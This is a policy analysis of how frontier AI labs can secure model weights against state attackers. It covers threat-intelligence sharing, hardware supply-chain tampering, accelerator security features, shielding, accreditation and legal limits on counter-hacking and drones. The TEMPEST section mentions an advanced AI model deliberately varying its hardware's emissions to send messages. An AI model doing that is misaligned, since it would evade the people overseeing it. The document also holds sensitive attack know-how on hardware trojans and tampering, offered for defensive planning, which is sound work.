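Some security professionals doubt that a lab would gain much from classified warnings, since large technology companies have their own intelligence teams. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told Congress that her group at Google builds "the most complete threat picture". She was describing her employer's product, but NSA quotes the head of its Collaboration Center as saying that industry is "just as important" to the agency's understanding of threats as its government partners. Google DeepMind belongs to the same company as Joyce's team, and CSET notes that Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attacks. These labs may already have the best commercially available threat intelligence.

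Audits of government sharing also give the sceptics plenty of support:

- In 2019 a joint report by several agencies' inspectors general, covered by C4ISRNET, found that information sharing had improved but that classification levels were still a barrier.
- DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of its threat information. As Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported, it was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".
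- Participants in CISA's automated programme fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the volume of shared indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the drop in volume happened because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.
- The volume then rose from about one million indicators in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024, but a single company supplied 89% of the public feed. HSToday's *OIG* adds that the number of users had fallen by 65% since 2020.

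The last finding means that companies receiving the government's public feed were mostly receiving another company's information.

These audits don't settle the question because they mainly measured a bulk feed of unclassified indicators. A lab would expect more specific warnings from the NSA, such as a phone call to say that a named intelligence service plans to break in through a particular supplier. No public audit shows how often agencies give such warnings or how often the warnings are right. The NSA says its private channel has exposed and stopped state attacks on its customers, but it has published little that would let outsiders check this.

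Agencies probably also see things that vendors miss, because some attacks leave vendors little to detect. Volt Typhoon mostly used legitimate tools installed on its victims' computers, so there was little malicious software for a security company to find. An OC5 operation against one lab might use new tools and servers that never touch another company. Google's huge number of users would then be little help in detecting it, whereas an agency inside the attacker's network might still see the preparations.

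A warning can also be useful without revealing any secrets about how the government learned of the threat. Just before Thanksgiving in 2023, the FBI phoned a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and told it that hackers had got into its network. Investigators found that Volt Typhoon had been there for more than 300 days.

Classified intelligence probably helps a lab facing a top state attacker, but how much depends on how often an agency learns of an operation in time and how often it can release a usable warning. Nobody outside government knows either figure. If, hypothetically, an agency learned of one in five OC5 operations in time and could warn the lab about half of those, the lab would hear about one in ten. Better access for labs might therefore disappoint, because even a perfect channel to the NSA for every lab would remove only the limit on releasing warnings.

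### What limits the supply

Agencies can lose the tools their knowledge depends on. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Many organisations still hadn't installed the fix in May, when North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, which locked up hundreds of thousands of computers. Russian hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage.

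The CIA lost many of its own tools in the same period. WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017, and in 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes. An internal review found that the agency's hacking unit had prioritized building cyber weapons over securing its own systems. It also concluded that the CIA might not have known about the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the documents.

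When tools like these leak, foreign services can search their networks for them and shut the agency out. The agency then loses access that might have produced a warning for a lab. The leaks also give officials a good reason to share less, particularly with a company whose defences are weaker than the CIA's. A foreign service that broke into a lab could read the government's warnings and work out what the NSA knew.

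Labs also have a reason to hesitate before reporting their weaknesses to the government, because doing so creates a second copy of that information. FinCEN, a financial-crime unit of the Treasury, took some of its systems offline after a break-in, and the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The CIA system was unclassified, according to The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, which cites the New York Times. There is no sign that hackers reached Gold Eagle, which the Treasury helps to run, but when it launched, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect the data.

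CISA, the agency that most companies deal with, also lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That year the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council where companies and officials had discussed threats in private, and CISA set up a replacement in 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The new council's charter leaves out the old one's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without them, a company that describes an attack in front of its competitors may worry about antitrust claims or trouble with regulators.

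Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project in October. The cuts to CISA matter less to a lab that can use the NSA's services for military contractors. A lab without military work has few alternatives to CISA, whose staff found the first trace of Salt Typhoon.

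## Trusted hardware and shielded buildings

Even a lab with loyal staff and timely warnings runs its models on machines that other companies designed, built and delivered. A foreign intelligence service could gain access by altering one of those machines on its way to the lab, without recruiting an engineer or breaking into the network. From outside the building, it may also be able to pick up signals that the equipment gives off.

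Intelligence services have tampered with equipment for decades. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document that described intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installing hidden devices, resealing the boxes and sending them on. Israeli intelligence sold Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. The pagers blew up in September 2024 and injured thousands of people.

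Evidence of tampering with computer chips is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on the server boards of Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro and two of its reported customers, Apple and Amazon, denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Labs therefore have to decide how much to spend on defending against an attack with no confirmed public example in their industry.

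### From design to rack

NVIDIA designs the accelerators (chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly) in most AI data centres. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, a packaging plant makes each accelerator in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation by joining two large processors and eight stacks of memory into a single unit. The unit sits on a substrate, a layer that connects it to the circuit board.

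Many companies handle these parts. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced deals to expand substrate production in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, packaging in South Korea, and testing in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. One Taiwanese company, KYEC, does nearly all of NVIDIA's chip testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

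| Stage | How a state could tamper | What the lab can check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Bribe a designer, or hide a flaw in circuitry that the chip company licenses from another firm | Very little, unless the chip company allows outside reviews |
| Fabrication | Change the masks (the stencils that print the circuit) or a step in the process | Take a few chips apart and compare them with the design, if the chip company will share it |
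| Packaging | Add or swap a small chip | X-ray a sample |
| Testing | Pass chips that should fail, or copy the secret keys that chips may receive at this stage | Repeat the tests on a sample, though copying keys leaves no trace on the chip |
| Board and server assembly | Add a component or install altered firmware, the software built into a device | X-ray boards against a known good one and check the firmware's digital signature |
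| Shipping | Intercept a delivery, alter it and reseal it | Use tamper-evident seals, escort deliveries and inspect on arrival |
| Installation | Send a technician who plugs in an extra device | Escort every visitor and inspect the racks afterwards |

An attack early in the supply chain is hard to find but also hard to direct at one lab. Fubon Research expects NVIDIA to supply about 8.2 million data-centre processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A factory worker in Taiwan is unlikely to know which of them will go to a particular lab, so he would have to alter a great many, and every altered chip that goes to another customer gives someone else a chance to discover the attack. An attacker who intercepts a lab's delivery knows whose machines he has, but he has to alter a finished product, and an inspection might reveal the change.

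In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a malicious circuit about the size of one logic gate. The circuit contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches on, but in normal use the charge leaks away. A program that switches the wire rapidly can fill the capacitor, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. Factory tests would almost certainly not trigger the circuit, and finding it by inspection would be difficult in a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, which has 208 billion transistors.

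Other attacks would damage a lab's work without stealing anything. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a hostile foundry, or a supplier of licensed circuitry, could make an accelerator's multipliers wear out early. The chip would pass its tests when new but make arithmetic errors later.

### What a buyer can do

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to write security requirements into their purchase contracts and make suppliers pass the same terms down to subcontractors, including firms four or five steps removed. People who develop critical components would go through SenL, the private vetting scheme. A lab can also ask for a hardware bill of materials, which lists the parts in a product. A task force led by CISA published a framework for these lists in 2023 (Friedman, 2023, *CISA supply chain task force releases Hardware Bill of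 Materials framework*). An accurate list helps a lab avoid suppliers it already distrusts, but it wouldn't reveal that a supplier was working for a foreign intelligence service.

Chip companies can also submit their products to outside reviewers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, publishes security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. and runs S.A.F.E., a review scheme. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that reviewers check whether real hardware meets the requirements and, if a product misses one, record whether it is still secure. The scheme is meant to guide designers rather than certify products, so a lab has to read the reviews and judge for itself.

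The lab can then inspect the hardware it receives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. They also want labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the security features work.

Sampling catches widespread tampering much better than targeted tampering. Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators and examines 300 with a test that never misses. If an attacker has altered 1,000, the lab has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If he has altered only 72, enough to fill one of NVIDIA's large racks, the chance falls to about 19%. Real tests miss some tampering, so the actual chances are lower in both cases.

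Without a government's help, a lab can make targeted tampering harder by ordering more machines than it needs and choosing at random which ones will hold the weights. It could also buy some through intermediaries, so that the shipping label doesn't name the lab.

Much of the checking has to happen before a chip is made, and only its designer can do it. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that engineers still depend on labour-intensive methods such as simulation to look for hidden circuits and leaks at that stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, recommends components that buyers can verify and verification methods that work at scale, including AI analysis. If AI makes these checks cheaper, chip companies will have less excuse for skipping them.

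Hardware experts quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) say that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to trade performance for security, and that the companies rarely ask leading security researchers to attack their products. Demand for accelerators exceeds supply, so even a rich lab has little leverage to get a slower but safer chip unless other large buyers ask for one too. Using several suppliers would help, but NVIDIA dominates the market, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that labs may need to compensate in other ways when they can't find enough suppliers.

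The main way to compensate for untrusted hardware is isolation. A hidden circuit that copies the weights still has to get them out of the building, which is hard on a network with no outside connection and a strict limit on outgoing data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that several layers of ordinary security could be enough even if the AI chips are insecure. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that labs would have to rely on compensating controls because they "don't have time to onshore the supply chain".

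Isolation protects much less against sabotage, because a chip that makes errors can damage the lab's work without sending anything out. The lab could rerun some calculations on another company's chips and compare the answers, though ordinary rounding differences might hide small errors.

### What the SL5 Standard requires of chips

Protecting weights inside a data centre also depends on features that designers build into the accelerator. An ordinary computer, called the host, gives each accelerator its work and can normally read its memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to keep its data safe even if an attacker controls the host. In their scheme:

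1. The accelerator starts up and checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. It refuses to run anything else.
2. It uses a secret key, built in during manufacture, to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. Whoever is about to send it data can check this proof without trusting the host.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator shuts the host out of its memory and only then decrypts them.
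4. It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators while they compute together.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back into its memory.

The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the key and anchors these checks. The connections need encryption because someone with physical access can tap them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes Attack, in which researchers extracted entire AI models by watching unencrypted traffic to a graphics processor.

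Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so an attacker who breaks that area can undermine the accelerator too. The manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist, which is a serious gap against a state. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They showed that it could also defeat the checks meant to prove an NVIDIA accelerator is running securely.

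Current chips also lack a defence against what the standard calls composition attacks, in which a hostile host sends instructions the lab has approved, but in an order that leaks the weights. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only an approved sequence, as a research design called Ascend-CC does for Huawei's AI chips. Another is to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no ordering of them can leak data. A lab could do that without the chip company's help, but it would complicate its engineers' work.

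No government is holding up the missing features, but buyers have to ask for them before tapeout, when a design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

The scheme also makes a lab depend on the chip company to protect the company's signing key, however well the lab protects its own building. Anyone who steals that key can write hostile firmware that every accelerator will accept as genuine. In 2022 Lapsus$, a criminal gang that included teenagers, broke into NVIDIA and leaked certificates that the company had used to sign software. Other criminals then used the certificates to disguise malware. These weren't the keys for accelerator firmware, but the attackers were far weaker than a state.

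### Knowing which suppliers to distrust

A government can help a lab most with suppliers by telling it where to look for tampering. In 1983 the United States learned that an ally had found a bug in the communications equipment at its own embassy. The NSA then replaced some 11 tons of equipment at the American embassy in Moscow, shipped the old equipment home and X-rayed it. Technicians found hidden devices in 16 IBM typewriters. The devices had been sending what typists wrote to Soviet listeners by radio, and some had been in place since 1976.

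The technicians mainly used X-rays and patient work, which any company can buy. The tip gave them a reason to take ordinary typewriters apart. A lab owns thousands of kinds of switch, cable, power supply and cooling pump, and can't examine them all this closely. If the government knew that a foreign service had a hold over the maker of one pump, telling the lab would help it more than a large increase in its inspection budget.

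The published equivalent is much cruder. The Federal Communications Commission, for instance, keeps a public list of telecoms equipment that it considers a national security risk, including products from Huawei and ZTE. A lab can avoid those at no cost. But most companies on a public list are ones that everyone already suspects, and a foreign service preparing an OC5 operation would more likely use an unknown subcontractor or an honest company with one corrupt employee.

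Nevo wants the Commerce Department to map the supply chain for AI hardware and software from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with components. The government could then draw up lists of trusted suppliers, which would give labs some of the benefit of its secret intelligence without revealing the source. But the lists would also show foreign intelligence services which companies to infiltrate, and a short list would make it harder for labs to spread orders among many suppliers.

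There isn't a good commercial substitute for this information, since the former intelligence officers whom a lab can hire may not disclose it.

### Trusted foundries and American-made chips

The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme accredits companies that make chips for sensitive military uses, so that the government can rely on every step of production. Thiergart and colleagues note that private firms can't use it unless they are government contractors.

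Access to the programme would do little for a lab's accelerators. The programme began in 2004 with IBM's factories, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, so the programme's best-known factories can't make a chip like Blackwell. They could make simpler parts, such as the chips that store keys or check firmware, but a reasonable alternative for those is an open-source design such as OpenTitan, which anyone can inspect for hidden flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that open-source processors are far slower than leading AI chips, but a chip that only guards keys doesn't need to be fast. The lab would still have to trust the factory that makes the chip.

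The United States can now manufacture the main processors of one leading AI accelerator. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for companies including NVIDIA and Apple, has run a factory in Phoenix at volume since late 2024 on its N4 process, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In July 2026, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the factory had made its first GB300s, an advanced version of Blackwell, which were then flown to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, also found that crucial packaging steps for Blackwell remained offshore. Intel makes its own most advanced processors in Arizona, but no leading lab trains its models mainly on Intel's chips.

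The remaining steps are moving slowly:

- TSMC's second Arizona factory should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips use a finer process than the first factory's.
- KYEC should begin high-volume testing in the United States in April 2027, with a $1.1 billion advance from NVIDIA.
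- Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a campus in Arizona, and NVIDIA has agreed to prepay it $1.5 billion, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reported. I-Connect007 expected the first plant to open in 2027 or 2028, and Amkor plans to finish the second phase by the end of 2029.

An accelerator that never leaves the United States between bare silicon and finished package might be available around 2028, when the SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5. Even then, much of the memory and most of the substrates would probably come from Asia.

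Making chips in Arizona helps security, but less than political speeches suggest. The factory is under American law, so the FBI can investigate its staff and Congress could require the government to vet them. Fewer people also handle chips that don't cross the Pacific. But a foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer in Phoenix as well as in Taiwan. TSMC's staff have already been targets, and in 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people, including former TSMC employees, over the theft of secrets about its newest chipmaking process.

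The government can't currently give a lab a fully trusted accelerator because it doesn't have one. Military equipment, including the F-35 fighter, contains chips from TSMC, and a government data centre for frontier AI would have to buy the same accelerators that labs use. In 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the military in secure facilities, but the program doesn't produce a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell.

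The defence industry has been looking for ways to use chips from factories it doesn't fully trust. NDIA, a trade association of American defence companies, published a paper on "quantifiable assurance", which means measuring how much confidence each check provides instead of relying on the factory's accreditation. If this works, private labs could use it too, and access to trusted foundries would matter less.

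### Encryption devices and anti-tamper technology

The SL5 Standard calls for two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites. Both must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public US standard that covers resistance to physical tampering as well as the quality of the encryption. Thiergart and colleagues consider the NSA's Type 1 devices a higher standard, but list whether a lab needs them as an open question.

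The case that commercial devices are good enough is strong because the NSA partly accepts it. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect information up to Top Secret with two layers of commercial encryption. The rule about two makers comes from that programme. The NSA publishes its approved products and its designs for combining them, so a lab can buy the same equipment and copy the layout.

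Using two devices is also a sensible precaution against a dishonest maker. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and could read much of what many of them sent. A customer that put a second, independent machine behind the first would have been much safer. The protection fails if both devices contain the same compromised chip or software, so a lab should check who supplies the makers.

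Certification doesn't guarantee security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. A Type 1 device could have hidden flaws too, though the NSA has probably tested it against attacks that commercial laboratories don't know about. A lab worried about this can avoid depending on the device by keeping each model at one site and carrying encrypted disks between sites, which is slower but doesn't reduce security.

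Commercial anti-tamper technology, which makes a device detect a physical attack and, for instance, erase its secrets, is weaker than the government's. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken every commercial hardware security module (a sealed device that guards cryptographic keys) they had obtained. Nevo wants agencies to license or release the anti-tamper technology that the government has held back, and CISA or the government's AI standards centre to run sites where specialists test AI hardware by attacking it.

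Nobody outside the government can say how much that technology would help. The military developed it for its own equipment, and an AI accelerator is hard to seal because it gives off more than a kilowatt of heat and usually needs liquid cooling. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around every part that holds unencrypted data, including the processor's cores, which is far more to protect than a small chip that stores keys.

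A lab can partly make up for weak anti-tamper technology with guards. Nobody can steal weights from an accelerator in transit, because it doesn't contain any yet. Once the weights are loaded, the accelerator sits in a locked room that vetted people may enter only in pairs, and the lab can destroy it at the end of its life. Stronger anti-tamper technology would therefore matter most against an insider who already has access to the room, or a team that breaks in.

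### TEMPEST and shielded racks

TEMPEST measures guard against spying on the signals that equipment gives off, some of which travel along power cables. Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding around the secure rooms, separate conditioning of the power supply and a ban on wireless devices. They also call for enclosures around the racks that process the weights, to weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The enclosures would also limit an unusual risk they mention, that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages.

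A reduction of 100 decibels cuts the strength of a radio field by a factor of 100,000. In open air the field weakens in proportion to distance, so a signal that a spy could have read from a kilometre away would be readable from only about a centimetre. A 60-decibel enclosure would reduce the range from a kilometre to a metre. That may be short enough in a building that already has shielded walls and a guarded perimeter, and the paper lists as an open question whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

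The NSA's specification for 100-decibel enclosures is public, and companies sell the enclosures. TEMPEST's limits on how strong a signal can be before someone can exploit it are classified, and the public version of the main test document omits them. An agency that knows these limits can shield a room exactly as much as necessary, whereas a lab has to pay for more shielding than it probably needs.

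Money can therefore replace most of this secret knowledge, but not all of it. Shielding works only at the frequencies it was designed for, and every rack needs openings for power, cooling and data, any of which can leak signals if the builder makes a mistake. Government specialists may also know of ways to read signals that the public specification doesn't address. A lab can hire engineers to measure what escapes, but they can test only for leaks they know about.

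### Who certifies the building

Thiergart and colleagues base their secure rooms on ICD 705, the intelligence community's building rules. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, and the rules generally forbid windows. Alarms must cover every way in, and guards have to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is left in the open, or 15 if it is in approved safes. A data centre can't keep its racks in safes, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply, and the lab would need guards on or near the site at all times.

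Private labs can buy trusted hardware and shielded buildings. But the published rules were written for rooms where people handle secret documents, and a data centre may need an updated version. For example, it is still unclear how to separate the power and cooling that several secure areas share.

Only the government can accredit a room under ICD 705. An official from an intelligence agency approves the plans and inspects the finished room, and a government TEMPEST specialist decides which countermeasures it needs. An agency will do this only for a room that will hold its own intelligence information. The SL5 Standard instead leaves the job to the lab's own security chief or site security manager.

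Self-certification is weak because the person who decides whether a data centre is ready works for the company that loses a great deal of money every week it stands idle. A lab could fix much of this by hiring an outside assessor, ideally a retired government accreditor, and promising to publish any refusal to certify or show it to its board. An outside assessor is probably good enough for judging the quality of the construction.

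Accreditation doesn't guarantee a secure building either, and construction needs supervision from the start. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet workers cast concrete off-site for its new embassy in Moscow, and the KGB hid so many listening devices in it that the United States stopped work in 1985. It eventually rebuilt the top floors with American workers and materials. A lab can supervise its builders closely if it is willing to build more slowly.

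An official accreditor also knows which techniques foreign intelligence services are now using against buildings and which contractors they have approached, while a private assessor's knowledge is only current up to when he retired from government service. A government could pass that information to a lab's assessor without accrediting the building. The lab would get most of the benefit, and the agency would not be responsible for a private data centre.

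## Legal powers reserved to the state

Some security measures would be crimes if a lab carried them out itself. A lab may not tap a suspected spy's phone, break into an attacker's computers or shoot down a drone. Its guards may not use as much force as guards at a nuclear weapons plant. A lab also can't have its secrets classified or punish a foreign government. How much these limits weaken a lab's security depends largely on whether the attacker wants to steal its weights or stop its work.

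### Breaking into the attacker's computers

Suppose an intruder copies part of a lab's model to a rented server abroad, and the lab's engineers find the intruder's password and could use it to delete the files. Doing so would be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which bans entering a computer without permission and has no exception for victims. The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies defend their own systems but does not let them break into anyone else's.

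The ban makes sense because attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counter-attack might hit a server belonging to a university that knows nothing about the theft. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, note that innocent victims of a counter-attack can sue under the same act.

A lab has much more freedom on its own network. It can set traps, record everything an intruder does there and redirect his traffic to a server it controls. It can also plant a file with a hidden tripwire that sends back the address of anyone who opens the file. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that a tripwire may break the law if it keeps reporting after a thief has moved the file to his own machine. A lab that hid one in a decoy set of weights would therefore run a legal risk just when the tripwire became useful. A lab could also be liable if an AI agent defending its network followed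 an intruder onto someone else's computer.

The lawful substitute is a court order. In 2020 Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it disable the internet addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal hacking network. Google took down dozens of web domains in a similar way in 2026. This works when the company that runs the server obeys American courts, but it would do little about a server that belongs to a foreign intelligence service.

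The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed in August, sets up a programme for vetted firms to break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million. A lab could benefit without joining by giving its evidence about an attacker to a participating company, which could then propose an operation to the government.

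The programme doesn't cover groups that are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, and these are the attackers that matter most here. A unit of China's Ministry of State Security would be excluded, for example. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so hackers who sell to a state only some of the time might still be covered.

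Participants also take on legal risk. The law firm Cooley's guide, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), explains that people harmed by an approved operation might still sue the company, that foreign hacking laws still apply and that the memorandum promises no compensation. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) raises the same worry.

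Some members of Congress want to allow private attacks on states as well. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque for hacking. Governments once gave these licences to private ships to attack enemy vessels, and the United States last issued them in 1815, according to Lawfare. The bill's targets would include foreign adversaries, according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). A House bill from August 2025 had made no progress by about March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

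Even with a licence, a lab would be a weaker opponent than the government. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, the hackers flooded them with junk traffic but stopped once they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a company wouldn't have that protection.

The ban on counter-hacking probably adds little to the risk of theft. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a lab that notices in time can lawfully cut its own connection. Once the thief has the whole file, he can put it on a disk that no hacker can reach. Mondaq's *Declassified* reports that the FBI's 2026 strategy includes court-authorised tools for remote disruption, but the FBI would face the same problem. Breaking into an attacker's systems is more useful before the theft,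 when an agency could wreck the servers and tools he was preparing, but that requires knowing about the plan, and a lab seldom would.

### Stopping drones

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Six months later Amazon said it couldn't restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The fences, cameras and guards at data centres are meant for intruders on foot.

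An American lab cannot legally shoot down a drone over its own data centre. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can bring up to 20 years in prison. Jamming the drone's radio link breaks communications law, and taking over its controls probably breaks the anti-hacking law.

*Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (6 U.S.C. 124n) exempts the Homeland Security and Justice departments from several of these laws when a drone credibly threatens a site it covers. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extended similar powers to state and local police. They must report serious interventions to the federal government within 48 hours, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. Their powers expire at the end of 2031.

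Another part of the same defence bill allows reasonable force to disable or destroy a threatening drone at nuclear weapons sites, DroneLife (2025) reported. Data centres have no equivalent, even if they hold a frontier model.

The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would let private owners of high-risk sites stop drones once their guards had completed federal training. It would also give them legal protection and provide $250 million in grants. The bill names nuclear power plants and important parts of the electricity grid but not data centres, though the homeland security secretary could presumably add them. According to its findings, private owners lack clear authority even to detect and track drones, because some detection systems intercept the radio link between drone and pilot.

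Without these powers, a lab can watch the sky with cameras and ask the police for help. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in one minute, so the police would usually arrive too late. A rich lab could instead pay to strengthen the roof, put netting over the cooling equipment, keep spare transformers and spread its work across several sites. It could also pay to build underground, which the UAE was considering for data centres after the Iranian attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

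Drones add little to the risk of theft. A spy could use one to land a receiver on a roof and pick up signals from the equipment, but the shielding that the SL5 Standard already requires should block those signals.

The risk of sabotage is more serious. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a finding that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. Amazon spreads its services across buildings so that others can take over when one fails. A lab that trains its best model at a single isolated site, as the SL5 Standard might require, wouldn't have that protection.

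Legal powers over drones would help against a small drone carrying explosives. They would have done little in the Gulf, where the attackers used military weapons during a war. Drones still got through the UAE's modern air defences.

### Guards and armed force

Any lab can hire armed guards, but private guards in the United States mostly have the same rights as other citizens. They can defend themselves and other people, but in most states they may not shoot someone just to stop a theft. In California, a guard who shot an unarmed man running away with a disk would probably face prosecution. But Texas, home to one of OpenAI's largest data centres, allows deadly force against some burglaries and night-time thefts.

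Energy Department rules let guards at nuclear weapons sites make arrests and use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon, or the theft of large amounts of plutonium, even if nobody's life is in immediate danger. Guards at nuclear power plants usually work for private companies, but since 2005 Congress has allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorise them to carry weapons, including machine guns, that other laws might deny them. The commission also requires at least ten armed responders at each plant.

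Congress could give a lab's guards similar powers, but a lab needs them less than a nuclear plant does, because it can erase its weights and a plant can't erase its plutonium. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the lab can keep the copies on disk encrypted. If intruders break in, staff can destroy the encryption keys, which nobody should be able to recover under RAND's SL5 list. So the guards only have to hold the intruders back until the keys are destroyed.

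Destroying the keys fails as a defence if nobody notices the intruders or if an insider disables the mechanism. It also gives a saboteur some of what he wants. The lab can recover if it keeps a second copy elsewhere, but then it has a second site to guard.

Situational Awareness, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns of attacks by special-forces teams and calls for data centres as well protected as the most secure military bases. Private guards couldn't beat such a team, whatever the law allowed them to do. Their job would be to delay it until soldiers or police arrived.

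No lab in the United States has to apply for state defence against a foreign raid, because a raid on American soil would be an attack on the country. Fear of the response probably protects American data centres better than any guard force. Data centres abroad depend on the host government's army and on how much the US government would risk to defend a company's building. Guards' lack of special powers therefore adds very little to the risk of theft at an American site, but more at a site near a hostile state.

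### Secrecy law

A government can imprison people for revealing its secrets. Stealing a company's trade secrets is also a crime, but the laws protecting government secrets are harsher and cover more kinds of leak. Aschenbrenner therefore overstates the difference when he lists the threat of prison for leaks among the powers that a private lab lacks.

| Protection | What it covers | Longest prison term |
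|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Whatever the employee agreed to keep secret | None, since the company can only sue |
| Trade-secret theft | Business secrets taken for someone else's economic benefit | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | Trade secrets taken to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Espionage Act | National defence information, in practice mostly classified | 10 years for mishandling or leaking it; life or death for some cases of passing it to a foreign government |
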